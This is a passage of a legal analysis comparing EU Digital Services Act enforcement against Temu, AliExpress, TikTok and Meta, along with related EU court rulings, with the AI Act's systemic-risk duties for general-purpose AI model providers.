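Article 34 of the DSA requires the company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of its service every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds.

| | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | AI Act, Article 55 |
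|---|---|---|
| Assessment | "Diligently", specific to the service, considering severity and probability | "Assess", plus state-of-the-art model evaluations |
| Mitigation | "Reasonable, proportionate and effective" | "Mitigate" |
| Level of risk that may remain | None stated | None stated |
| Outside check | Independent audit every year | None in the article, though the Code provides for outside evaluators |
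| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The word "effective" helps the Commission, because a platform can choose a safeguard carefully and still break the law if the safeguard does not work. Article 55 does not contain this word, but a safeguard that achieves nothing does not "mitigate" a risk either. The omission would therefore help an AI provider mainly when its safeguard works a little and the Commission wants it to work better. The words "reasonable" and "proportionate" help the platform, which can refuse a measure that costs far too much for what it achieves.

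### The cases so far

A DSA case can end in a final decision, with or without a fine, or in commitments that the Commission makes binding. Before a final decision, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings, which it may later drop or change. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, counted three DSA fines by late July 2026. The fine against the social network X did not concern risk assessment or mitigation.

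| Company | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Blue checkmark, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Final decision, €120 million |
| Temu | Assessment of the risk from illegal products | Final decision, €200 million |
| AliExpress | Assessment and mitigation of the risk from illegal products | Final decision, €550 million |
| AliExpress | Complaints, advertising transparency and checks on traders, among other things | Binding commitments |
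| TikTok | A rewards programme launched without a prior risk assessment | Binding commitments |
| Meta | Tools for reporting illegal content and contesting removals | Binding commitments |
| TikTok | Addictive design, children's accounts, "rabbit holes" | Preliminary findings |
| Meta | Children under 13, addictive design, scam advertisements | Preliminary findings |

Meta's recent commitments contain little about systemic risk. Under measures the Commission made binding on 30 November, users will reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

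### Temu and AliExpress

The European Commission fined Temu on 28 May 2026 for a poor risk assessment. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. It had also not properly examined how its recommendations and influencer programme could spread illegal products.

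The Commission criticised the reasoning in Temu's report and also had an independent testing organisation buy products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance data also showed high rates of illegal products. The Commission concluded that Temu had seriously underestimated how often shoppers would come across them.

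A small sample can be enough for this kind of conclusion. Suppose a marketplace estimates that 5% of its chargers are unsafe, and testers buy 100 at random and find that 30 fail. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 22% to 40%, so the estimate is clearly wrong. (The Commission's press release gives no percentages, and it describes the chargers as "selected", so the real sample may not have been random.)

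The Temu decision fits the narrower view of the AI Office's role well. The Commission used its own tests to show that the company's assessment was poor, and did not have to decide what share of unsafe chargers was acceptable. The same criticism would apply to an AI provider that judged its model's biological risk from published research on other companies' models.

*EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Temu disagreed with the decision. Temu had until 28 August to submit an action plan. *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the Commission expected a "state-of-the-art risk assessment" backed by scientific evidence. A board of national regulators then had a month to give its opinion on the plan, and the Commission had another month to decide whether the plan was good enough. The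 AI Act has no equivalent procedure, although a provider could offer similar commitments during a structured dialogue.

In July the Commission went further, faulting AliExpress for both assessment and mitigation. According to Retail Insight Network's *EU fines AliExpress €550m*, the company had not properly checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious listings, and had overstated how well its detection and removal systems worked because it ignored the gap between the number of moderators and the amount of content they had to review.

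AI providers that rely on human review could make the same mistake. If a model's filters flag a million conversations a day and 20 reviewers can each read 500 a day, the reviewers see only 1% of them. A Model Report that described human review as a strong safeguard without giving those figures would be easy to challenge.

On mitigation, the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the company failed to take effective measures against the spread of illegal products. This is a judgment about results, so it supports the view that the Commission may look beyond a company's process. But product safety law already defined which products were illegal, so the Commission did not have to decide for itself how dangerous a charger may be. It would have no such standard to apply to an AI model, because no law defines how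 much help with hacking a model may give.

The Commission fined AliExpress despite the company's earlier commitments. In June 2025 it had accepted those commitments, which included outside monitoring, and issued preliminary findings on illegal products at the same time, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. The fine covered conduct until at least that month, according to Corder (2026) in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said that it did not adequately reflect the company's improvements. An AI provider would have a somewhat better argument, because Article 101 of the AI Act expressly requires the Commission to take commitments into account when it sets a fine.

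### TikTok and Meta

The cases about social media are closer to a dispute over acceptable risk. No law sets how many sad videos an app may show a teenager, so the Commission has to decide when a legal but possibly harmful design becomes unacceptable, and it has done so only in preliminary findings.

On 6 November 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of drawing users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had identified some of these risks itself, but that the Commission thought it had neither analysed them properly nor set appropriate safeguards. The Commission considered TikTok's existing "not interested" button ineffective. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok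 to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to users' explicit preferences. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

If these findings become final, they will support a fairly broad power to reject a company's safeguards, because the Commission would be finding that a company saw a risk and acted on it but did not do enough. The Commission would also be asking for a change to the product's basic design. An AI provider that relied on a warning message to stop people from asking for dangerous laboratory advice could expect a similar approach.

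In its case on addictive design at Meta, the Commission also criticised both the company's risk assessment and its safeguards. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta left autoplay and infinite scroll out of its assessment, disregarded information about how long minors used its apps at night, and offered time-management tools that users could easily dismiss. Besides Meta's documents, the Commission drew on scientific literature and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction.

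In the case about children under 13, the Commission could use a limit Meta had set for itself, because Meta's terms ban these children. They can get past the ban by entering a false date of birth. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) calls Meta's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" and cites evidence that roughly 10% to 12% of children under 13 use Instagram or Facebook. The comparison with AI is fairly direct, because a provider's Framework also contains limits the provider chose and should enforce.

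The Commission also used its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors to judge Meta. AI providers still have no such guidelines on acceptable systemic risk.

The newest findings, dated 3 December, concern scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Meta did not properly assess how likely and how severe this risk was, or study scammers' recurring tactics, such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures. The risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. An AI provider that reported the same weak safeguard in four successive Model Reports would also find it hard to argue that it was managing the risk.

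The Commission found fault with the assessment in all these cases against Temu, AliExpress and Meta, and in the November case against TikTok. None of them involves a company that assessed a risk well, explained it candidly and simply accepted more of it than the Commission liked. The two views of the AI Office's role differ on cases of that kind, such as the well-argued tier of 65% that the Commission's scientists thought should be 60%. The DSA record therefore shows that the Commission is willing to test a company's claims and reject its safeguards, but not that it may override a sound assessment.

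The closest parallel to releasing an AI model is a small case from 2024. TikTok had launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos, and the Commission suspected that TikTok had not assessed the addictive effects before launch. The Commission opened proceedings in April and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily within days. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, so no court had to decide how addictive the programme was.

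Most cases have taken much longer. The Commission fined Temu almost 19 months after opening proceedings, and issued its findings on scam advertisements more than two and a half years after opening that investigation. It would probably have to use its faster powers against a frontier model.

### What the EU courts have said about digital regulation

The General Court has ruled on several disputes about the EU's new digital laws. The rulings discussed here concern who must comply, who must pay and what a company may challenge, and they give little guidance on how much discretion the Commission has over risk.

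In *Amazon EU v Commission* (2025), the court upheld the DSA rule that imposes stricter duties on marketplaces with more than 45 million users. It held that the legislature had wide discretion and had not made a manifest error in thinking that such platforms could pose systemic risks. The case concerned the discretion of Parliament and the Council in writing the law, however, whereas an AI provider would be challenging the Commission's discretion in applying one.

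In *Meta v Commission* and *TikTok v Commission* (2025), the General Court annulled the decisions that charged the two companies the fees large platforms pay for their supervision. The fees depend partly on how many users a platform has, and the Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions. The court held that the Commission should have adopted the method in a delegated act, a general rule that Parliament or the Council can block. It left the decisions in effect temporarily so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

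A company can therefore win because the Commission used the wrong legal instrument, even if the Commission's calculation was sensible. If the Commission announced a general formula for acceptable AI risk in a decision against one provider, that provider could try the same argument. The argument would be weaker under the AI Act, which does not require the Commission to put such a formula in a delegated act.

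Apple's case concerned the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital companies as "gatekeepers". Apple had argued that its five app stores were separate services, so that only the iPhone store was large enough for the law to cover. The Commission treated them as one service, and on 8 July 2026 the General Court (2026) agreed. The judges interpreted the law's definition of an app store themselves and found that Apple had produced no evidence that people used the five stores for different purposes.

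The court also held that the Commission may consider every relevant factor, and that it especially needs to do so when it does not intend to accept a company's description of its own services. The AI Office could cite this if a provider divided a risk into small parts and called each one acceptable. But the court treated the dispute as a question of legal classification and did not base its reasoning about the app stores on any margin of assessment. The judgment is therefore of little help to the Commission in a dispute about how dangerous a model is.

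The procedural parts of the judgment may matter more to AI providers. Apple tried to use its challenge to the gatekeeper decision to contest one of the duties of gatekeepers. The General Court refused to consider that argument because the decision neither applied nor relied on that duty. By the same reasoning, a provider contesting its model's classification as posing systemic risk probably could not argue in that case that Article 55 is invalid. It would have to wait for a decision that applies Article 55, such as a fine. Anyone testing Palumbo's constitutional argument in court would face the same delay.

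Apple also lost its challenge to the Commission's view that iMessage was a messaging service covered by the law. The Commission had stated this view in the reasons for its gatekeeper decision but imposed no duties on iMessage, so the statement had no binding legal effect. If the Commission closed an AI case without acting but wrote that the provider's safety margin was too small, the provider probably could not sue over that remark. But under the court's reasoning, the Commission would probably have to examine the point again before relying on it in a later case.

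A challenge to the AliExpress fine would be much more informative. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) says that the company reportedly planned to appeal. In an appeal, the General Court would have to decide how closely to review the Commission's criticism of a company's risk assessment, and whether the word "effective" gives the Commission discretion over how much risk may remain. Its answers would be the best indication yet of how it would treat Article 55.

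### How far platforms resemble models

Harms from online platforms usually leave evidence that investigators can collect. They can buy and test a charger, count scam advertisements or ask how many ten-year-olds have an account. But the most serious risks from AI models may produce no evidence until it is too late to prevent the harm.

Even a failure that testers could observe may be too rare for a small test to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 attempts, testers would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the public made a million such attempts each month, about ten would produce a dangerous answer, and these might go unnoticed.

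AI models are easier to examine than online platforms in one respect, because the AI Office can run the same hacking tasks before and after a provider adds a safeguard and get an answer within weeks. Finding out whether a video feed damages teenagers' mental health takes longer. The AI Office's main difficulty would be connecting a test score to real harm, whereas in the social media cases the Commission can see how people use the product but has to show that its design harms them.

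The comparison with platforms also fits some AI risks better than others. Harmful manipulation is much like a platform risk, because it would affect many users and researchers could study it as it happened. Cyber offence is partly observable, since victims sometimes discover attacks and can trace the tools. Biological misuse and loss of control fit least well. For those risks, the Temu case still supports the need for evidence about the company's own product, but the AliExpress case gives much less guidance on how to judge whether safeguards are effective.

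The Commission could reasonably expect a more thorough assessment from an AI provider than from an online marketplace, while accepting that the provider cannot supply the same kind of proof. A marketplace that underestimates the number of unsafe chargers can correct its estimate the following year, although some people may already have been hurt. An AI provider may not have that chance if it underestimates a catastrophic risk.

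In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse and regards the Commission's investigation as a critical test of the DSA. The evidence of harm is unusually clear, but only because thousands of images were already circulating.

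OpenAI will soon have to comply with both laws. Around the beginning of September 2026, the Commission placed ChatGPT under the DSA's stricter rules, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Those rules apply four months after the Commission notifies the company, so OpenAI's first assessment under Article 34 is due around the turn of the year. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the provider of a model that is part of such a service should be presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless the model poses significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI could try to rely on this presumption for the risk of manipulation through ChatGPT. That argument would be much less convincing for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, because that risk does not depend on how many people use a chatbot.
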